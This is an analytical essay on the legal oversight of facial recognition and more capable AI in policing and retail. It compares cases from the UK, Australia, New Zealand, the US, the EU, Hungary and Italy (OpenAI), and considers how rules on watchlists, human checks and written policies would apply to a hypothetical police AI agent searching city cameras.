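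By mid-2023 nearly 400 British shops were using Facewatch's facial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. One customer said the system had saved a business with 23 shops £50,000 since 2020, or about £2,200 a shop. In April 2025 the ICO repeated that retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition against crime, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*. The government's planned code for businesses could set more specific limits.

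### Why the outcomes differed

| | Rite Aid | Bunnings | Foodstuffs | Facewatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal question | Did careless use injure customers without enough benefit? | Did the company reasonably believe it needed the cameras? | Was the intrusion necessary and proportionate, given the safeguards? | Did the interest in preventing crime outweigh customers' rights? |
| Evidence of benefit | Hardly discussed | Matches, alerts and footage of violence | Estimated 16% fall in serious harm | No published measurement |
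| When the regulator ruled | Three years after use ended | Three years after use ended | After a trial it had monitored | While shops were using it |
| Outcome | Five-year ban | Scanning lawful; notice and procedures inadequate | Lawful with safeguards | Breaches, no penalty |

Some of the difference comes from the facts. Rite Aid tested nothing, told nobody and kept its photographs indefinitely, so it would probably have lost in any of these countries. Foodstuffs might well have satisfied the FTC. Rite Aid also shared photographs across the chain, so a picture from the Bronx could trigger a false alert in Los Angeles. Separate lists for each shop prevent that and, because they are shorter, produce fewer false alerts. Facewatch's shared list makes it easier to catch thieves who move between shops, but an innocent person added by mistake can also be flagged in other shops.

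The Bunnings case shows most clearly how the legal test can change the outcome, because the Commissioner and the tribunal judged the same system. A test of reasonable belief favours the retailer when evidence is limited. If Bunnings had needed to prove that the cameras reduced violence, its count of matches would not have been enough.

Webster also acted early enough to influence the safeguards before the trial and ask for a higher threshold before permanent use. Kind and the FTC ruled on systems that their owners had stopped using years earlier. By then, a better policy could do little for the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

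Early involvement gave Webster a conflict of interest, because he had to judge a trial he had recommended. Sagen argues that this, and the effort both sides had put in, created a risk of bias towards calling the trial a success. One remedy would be for the regulator to choose the evaluator and the company to pay. I would still prefer a regulator with this conflict to one that steps in after eight years of false accusations.

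### Should police and shops follow the same rules?

William Page, who criticised the narrowness of *Thompson and Carlo*, argues in another post for Inforrm that British law should treat police and shops alike. He writes that the law depends on "who is behind the camera, not in front of it". A person walking to a supermarket could pass a police van and then a shop's cameras, and have different rights if each made the same mistake.

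Page concentrates on the purposes for which police and shops can use biometric data. Police can use it only for law enforcement, such as investigating crimes or protecting public security. Shops rely on a broader ground, preventing or detecting "unlawful acts", which includes civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some have used it to remove people for breaking the rules of the premises, or to list "troublemakers". Page would limit all live facial recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes. He expects this to affect few retailers, since most already say they use it against theft and violence.

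The police arguably need stricter rules than shops because they can arrest people and search them by force. But being turned away from the only pharmacy or supermarket nearby is also serious, and a shop's alert can lead to an arrest, as the casino match in Reno did. These harms seem similar enough to justify the same minimum standards for both, even if the police need extra ones.

Page's change alone would not provide them. A shop could have a proper purpose and still use software that nobody had tested for bias, because the equality duty would not apply to it. It could also put the wrong person on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch complained that shop employees created Facewatch's watchlists with no criminal threshold and no information from the police. Foodstuffs adds someone only after two trained employees confirm from supporting evidence that the person meets its criteria. A British code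 could require at least that check, and a way for people to challenge an entry before other shops act on it.

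## Whether existing law can oversee more capable AI

Britain is writing a dedicated law for police facial recognition, but not for AI in general. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned bills, included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. DLA Piper (2026) says the government has instead chosen to put AI rules into reforms of particular sectors, such as the planned Police Reform Bill.

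Police are already exploring AI tools beyond facial recognition. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues report in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that forces are looking at software that searches CCTV for objects and clothing, and that Cumbria Constabulary has tried one such product. Officers also told them about suppliers who repackage an ordinary language model as a specialist police tool without explaining how it works.

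### Adapt the old law or write a new one?

Since a white paper in March 2023, British governments have mostly left AI to existing regulators, which apply shared principles such as fairness and transparency in their own fields. The same language model can summarise a patient's notes and draft a letter refusing an insurance claim. Health and financial regulators each understand what a mistake in their own field could do, while a single AI regulator would have to learn about both fields.

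General law also applies immediately to products that nobody foresaw. Parliament was not thinking about facial recognition when it wrote the equality duty, but the duty still led South Wales Police to get its software tested. American consumer law covered Rite Aid's facial recognition cameras even though there was no federal law on biometrics.

The main weakness of this approach is that it usually takes effect after the technology is in use. The ICO published its first audit of police facial recognition eight years after the South Wales trials began. Big Brother Watch complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology spread through police forces and businesses in the meantime without any legislation specific to it. Ministers have in effect accepted this argument for facial recognition, the AI technology on which British courts have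 tested the older laws most thoroughly.

The best-known British case for a new statute is the Ryder Review of 2022, which the barrister Matthew Ryder led for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Ryder found the law on biometrics fragmented and out of date. He called for legislation covering public bodies and companies, and for a suspension of live facial recognition in public until binding rules existed. The Institute has since argued for an independent regulator and for duties that increase with the risk. A statute would let Parliament decide whether police should have a power at all, whereas the judges in *Bridges* and *Thompson and Carlo* mainly asked whether the police had described their own power clearly enough.

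Asress Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that bans and suspensions would have prevented more than 900 arrests in a year and deprived the police of the experience and bias tests needed to write good rules. He counts the Ryder Review among the proposals for a "blanket prohibition", which overstates what it asked for. His point about losing this evidence is a fair objection to a total ban, but a suspension can exempt supervised tests. The National Physical Laboratory made its recordings in 2022, when South Wales Police had still not returned to regular use of live facial recognition.

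Gikay wants a general statute, with detailed rules under it that ministers and regulators can update. JUSTICE and Oswald and colleagues want something similar but disagree with him about how strict it should be.

Oswald and colleagues argue that a law with a fixed list of technologies would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. They would instead regulate activities carried out for law enforcement, such as inferring something from a person's body or behaviour, or tracking someone's clothes through video. Any of these activities would be an offence unless the organisation met the statute's conditions. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already works this way for some kinds of surveillance.

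JUSTICE would also require that a method be scientifically valid. This would matter for emotion recognition, which is meant to infer what someone feels from their face or voice. Gikay points out that the same expression can mean different things in different cultures and situations, so it is hard for these systems to link an expression to something like deception. A court can already ask whether a measure serves its aim, but the judges in *Thompson and Carlo* indicated that expert evidence would rarely help in a judicial review. Under a statutory test of validity, someone with the relevant expertise would answer that question before police bought the product.

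Gikay's rules centre on the seriousness of the crime. Police could always search for missing and vulnerable people. For any other purpose, they would have to be addressing serious harm, and they would need an independent body's agreement to scan a crowd for an offence punishable only by a fine or a short prison term. He cites the Home Office's survey of 3,920 people, in which 88–89% accepted live facial recognition for terrorism and murder, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour.

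However, he would let police add minor offenders to a watchlist whose main purpose was to find serious ones. The Met can already list suspected serious criminals wherever it uses the cameras, so it could nearly always claim that purpose. The exclusion would have more effect if it applied to each person on the list.

They also disagree about whom the law should cover. Gikay would limit it to law enforcement authorities and leave shops to data protection law, because police have coercive powers and much more data. JUSTICE, like Oswald and colleagues, would include private organisations doing similar work. Oswald and colleagues seem to have the better argument for new technologies, since police and businesses increasingly share images and equipment, and a rule covering only one of them would be easy to get around.

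A flexible statute shares a weakness with the government's plan. If the second layer, which would contain the rules on "who" and "where", came late or was vague, police would have only general principles much like those already in data protection law.

### What the EU bans

The EU chose a specific statute. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public, which includes live facial recognition, with three exceptions:

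- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

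Most of the Met's hotspot deployments would probably be illegal under these rules. Shoplifting is not on the list of crimes, scanning for 15,000 people on a watchlist is hard to describe as a search for specific people, and the Met authorises its own deployments. The Act therefore settles whether finding ordinary suspects justifies scanning a crowd, a question the British judges never had to decide.

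Retrospective searches are legal but count as high-risk. Police will generally need approval from a judge or another authority no later than 48 hours after starting a search, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence of a crime. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. No amendment in 2026 appears to have changed the ban on live use.

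Statewatch warns Britain not to copy the Act, whose safeguards it calls vague at best and easy to circumvent at worst. The first serious test of the ban came within weeks.

### Hungary and the banned Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed three amendments in 24 hours, without public consultation. They required police to ban assemblies that display or promote homosexuality, which in effect meant Pride marches, and made attending one an offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). They also let police use facial recognition for any minor offence, even jaywalking.

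*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by Simon, Iwańska and other lawyers and campaigners at four civil liberties groups, explains how the searches work. Police send a still image to a system run by the national forensic institute. At a march, the image would probably come from their own video. The system compares the face with templates made from official photographs, including those on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which match, if any, is the person in the picture. Police don't have to draw up a watchlist, because the database already contains most of the population.

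The European Commission did not say whether this was legal. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that it depended on whether police searched in real time or afterwards. The Act's definition of real time includes short delays, and Simon and colleagues cite the Commission's guidelines, under which a search counts as real-time unless the person has probably left the scene. They argue that the Hungarian law allows real-time searches because police can connect directly to the system during a march. But they inferred this from the legislation, and had to ask the police and the EU's AI Office for the facts.

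Under this definition, an officer who searched a marcher's face ten minutes after filming it would break the ban, but one who searched the same image the next morning would not. The delay makes little difference to the marcher, because a fine that arrives in the post two weeks later could deter her from attending as well as an officer who approaches her in the street. The Act did not restrict the next morning's search at all, because the rules on retrospective searches had not yet taken effect.

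Older law applies to both live facial recognition and later searches of existing images. The ruling in *Glukhin* covered the search of a protester's online pictures as well as the live cameras, and the "strictly necessary" test for police data applies no matter how long an officer waits before running a search.

At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest on 28 June 2025 despite the ban, and police said in July that they would not punish attendees. It is unclear whether police ran any face searches. That September, shortly before another banned march in Pécs, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) was still calling for the Commission to start proceedings against Hungary. The Commission does not appear to have started any over facial recognition.

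The legal basis for the ban on marches began to weaken in April 2026, for other reasons. The ban relied on a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what children could see about homosexuality, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this law breached EU law. The same month, Viktor Orbán lost an election after 16 years in power. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law.

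The power to search faces lasted longer. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that it was still in force in June, when six organisations asked the new government to restore the earlier, narrower law. They also wanted a public consultation on which offences were serious enough to justify facial recognition. It is unclear whether the October vote changed the power.

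Hungary is a hard test, because its government was already defying the EU on related matters and the ban was only six weeks old. The Act's penalties did not apply until August 2025, after the Budapest march. But the dedicated statute had the same difficulties as older law in Moscow and Buenos Aires. Outsiders still could not find out how police used the system, and enforcement depended on an institution that was slow to act. The Act did give campaigners a specific rule to cite, which might have been enough against a government worried about losing in court.

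### What made facial recognition governable

Courts and regulators examined facial recognition despite delays, and five features of the technology and its use helped them. People could see it in use, and they knew who was using it. It did one thing, which testers could measure. An officer checked each match before acting, and the police had a written policy that a court could read. The table shows whether the same is true of three more capable kinds of AI: software that searches all of a city's video for certain behaviour, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal.

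| | Behaviour search | General-purpose model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible use | No | No | No |
| Identifiable user | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not the model's developer | Yes, but responsibility for each step is less clear |
| One measurable function | Only for narrow tasks | No | No |
| Human confirms each result | Yes, but with less to check it against | Only if someone redoes part of the work | Only where the system has to stop |
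| Written policy | Yes, if it names the behaviour | Yes, for each use | Yes, and software can enforce some of it |

**Visibility** is the condition most likely to disappear. Edward Bridges saw a van in Queen Street, and Silkie Carlo watched officers stop Shaun Thompson. The public is less likely to notice behaviour software running on cameras installed years ago, or an officer at a desk asking a language model to summarise a case file. As the American arrest cases show, people cannot challenge what they do not know about. A public register of the systems each force uses would partly restore visibility, and JUSTICE wants the law to require one.

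The user will normally still be identifiable, because a police force runs the system and a court can order the force to stop. The supplier is harder to trace. If a force buys a product built on another company's language model, it may not know which model it is using or when the developer changes it. Without that information, the force could hardly check the software for bias, as *Bridges* requires. This is a strong reason to make suppliers disclose the underlying model and tell the force before they replace it.

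Facial recognition has one measurable function. Mansfield could count the errors because there was a correct answer to who each recruit was, but there is no correct answer to whether someone looks suspicious. Testers can measure performance on narrower tasks, such as detecting a knife or a person who has fallen onto a railway track. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and a good result on summarising witness statements is little evidence of how well it ranks suspects. A force would need to test each use separately and retest it after each update.

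The **human check** also becomes weaker. An officer with a facial recognition alert can compare two photographs and ask the person for identification. If software flags a man as suspicious, she has nothing similar to check, and the flag may influence how she interprets what he does next. To check a summary of 500 pages, she has to read many of them. Oswald and colleagues worry that officers could become the "long arm of the algorithm". The casino arrest in Reno suggests that this worry is realistic even for facial recognition, since the officer trusted the match over the identification he was holding.

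The requirement for a written policy transfers best to more capable AI, because a court can ask for one whatever the technology. AI agents may be easier to control than officers in one respect, since a developer can make an agent record every search and prevent it from opening a database without an approved reason. A complete log would provide far better evidence than the anonymous user accounts in Buenos Aires did, provided that somebody outside the force could read it.

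### A police agent on a city's cameras

Suppose a commander tells an AI agent to look for suspicious behaviour on all of a city's cameras one evening. It flags a man who has walked around a car park twice. It then searches earlier video for his coat, traces him back through a dozen cameras to a block of flats, compares his face with custody photographs, and sends an officer his name with advice to stop him.

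The court in *Bridges* examined who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The agent starts without a watchlist. Anyone can become a target if the software rates their behaviour as suspicious, which is at least as open-ended as South Wales Police's category of people "where intelligence is required". A court following *Bridges* would probably reject this instruction easily. The instruction also resembles the stop-and-search power that the European Court of Human Rights rejected in 2010, except that the hunch comes from software instead of a police officer.

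A better policy would name the conduct, such as trying the doors of several parked cars. It could also require an officer to have reasonable suspicion before the agent identifies anyone. JUSTICE proposes a similar requirement for live deployments and searches by phone.

The "where" question is harder. In *Bridges*, a good answer to "who" might also have settled "where", but here the police are not looking for anyone in particular, so every camera is equally relevant. A rule could limit the agent to crime hotspots, but the man's flat may be miles outside one. The policy would have to specify whether the agent can follow him there and how far back in time it can search.

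It would also need to cover what the software can do after it flags someone, which the two British cases did not raise. The agent assembles a record of where a man spent his evening, and each step intrudes further on his privacy. The Court of Appeal called the momentary scan of Bridges negligible, but it could hardly say the same of this record. One solution is to require an officer's approval before the agent searches older video, and again before it puts a name to a face, though this would be a weak check if the officer had to approve hundreds of requests a night.

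Software that looks for suspicious conduct could easily flag mostly innocent people. Suppose the cameras capture a million people in a day, 100 of whom are about to commit a crime. If the software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts, and about 11 of every 12 people it flags will be innocent. These error rates are invented and probably lower than real software would achieve on such a vague task.

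*Thompson and Carlo* suggests that a court might well uphold a detailed policy written by the force without asking whether the agent followed it or could recognise the behaviour it described. The equality duty would help more, because it would require the force to find out whether the agent flagged some groups more than others. The force could hire actors of different ages and races to do the same things in front of the cameras, and compare how often the agent flagged them. This would show whether the agent treated the same conduct differently depending on who did it, but not whether it was right about anyone's intentions.

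Parliament could also extend an older law, the Investigatory Powers Act. Oswald and colleagues point out that it already regulates how intelligence agencies keep and search large collections of data about people who are mostly of no interest to them. They think a store of CCTV images kept for analysis would almost certainly fall under those rules if an intelligence agency held it, and they see no good reason to exempt the police. The Act seems a better model for searching a city's video than rules designed for a camera van, because most of the intrusion comes from being able to search the recordings later.

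The government's planned oversight body may cover AI agents. The Home Office says the body will oversee "current and future technologies" and make recommendations to ministers about emerging ones. But it could seek an injunction only if a police force had broken a rule, so someone would first have to write rules for agents.

### Italy against OpenAI

Regulators have already tried to apply general law to a general-purpose model. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked the service there.

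ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data, given people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. It made these changes within a month, under a general law from 2016. The Garante had power over OpenAI because the company wanted to keep its Italian users, whereas Clearview had no European customers to lose.

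The penalty took much longer and was not upheld. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes as the first under the GDPR over generative AI. The Garante mainly found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without identifying a proper legal basis. It also found that the company had not reported the data breach or explained its practices clearly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

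A court in Rome suspended the Data Protection Authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal and the court needed only the first, that Italy no longer had jurisdiction.

Unlike Clearview, OpenAI has a European office and so answers to one lead authority. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante adopted its decision.

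The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Board had concluded that a case should move to the new lead authority if the company sets up an establishment while the case is pending. The court added that jurisdiction could not depend on the type of violation, because a regulator would then have to examine the merits of a case before knowing whether it had jurisdiction.

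That reasoning is sensible, and other authorities had already handed their files to Ireland. But it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by opening an office before the final decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this a structural weakness in European enforcement. One remedy would be to fix jurisdiction on the day an authority opens its investigation, although a company might then face several investigations at once, as Clearview did.

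Any European authority could fine Clearview, but none could make it pay. OpenAI presents the reverse problem, because an authority could probably collect a fine from it, but only one authority can take the lead against it. In both disputes, the argument about jurisdiction has taken years. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on people's data, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to address that question next. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

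*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This summary omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It also undervalues the 2023 suspension, which achieved more than the fine. National authorities can still take such urgent measures after the Rome ruling, but normally for no more than three months.

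### Could training a model count as monitoring?

The Upper Tribunal ruled that Clearview monitors people, even though nobody at the company looks at what it collects. The ruling could affect other companies that scrape the web, including those that train AI models.

The ruling changes little for the largest AI companies. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe, and the UK version does the same for people in Britain, so the ICO already has jurisdiction over a company with British users. The ruling matters more for companies that take data from Britain but sell nothing there, such as a business that compiles training data for American developers.

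Such a company could argue that, unlike Clearview, it does not serve investigators or organize its data around individuals. A training set usually consists of documents, and the developer wants the model to learn how language works, not what a particular person did. On that argument, ordinary training would probably not count as monitoring.

The ruling's second route, which covers processing "related to" monitoring by a company's customers, is less predictable. Clearview had sold its service for such monitoring. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that some customers will use it to look people up, but only as one use among thousands. A company that sold an agent for checking the backgrounds of tenants or job applicants would be much closer to Clearview, even if it used the same model.

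Clearview has appealed, and the Court of Appeal may narrow the ruling that the ICO has jurisdiction over the company. Even if it does not, the ICO would still have to show that the scraping was unlawful and then enforce its decision abroad.
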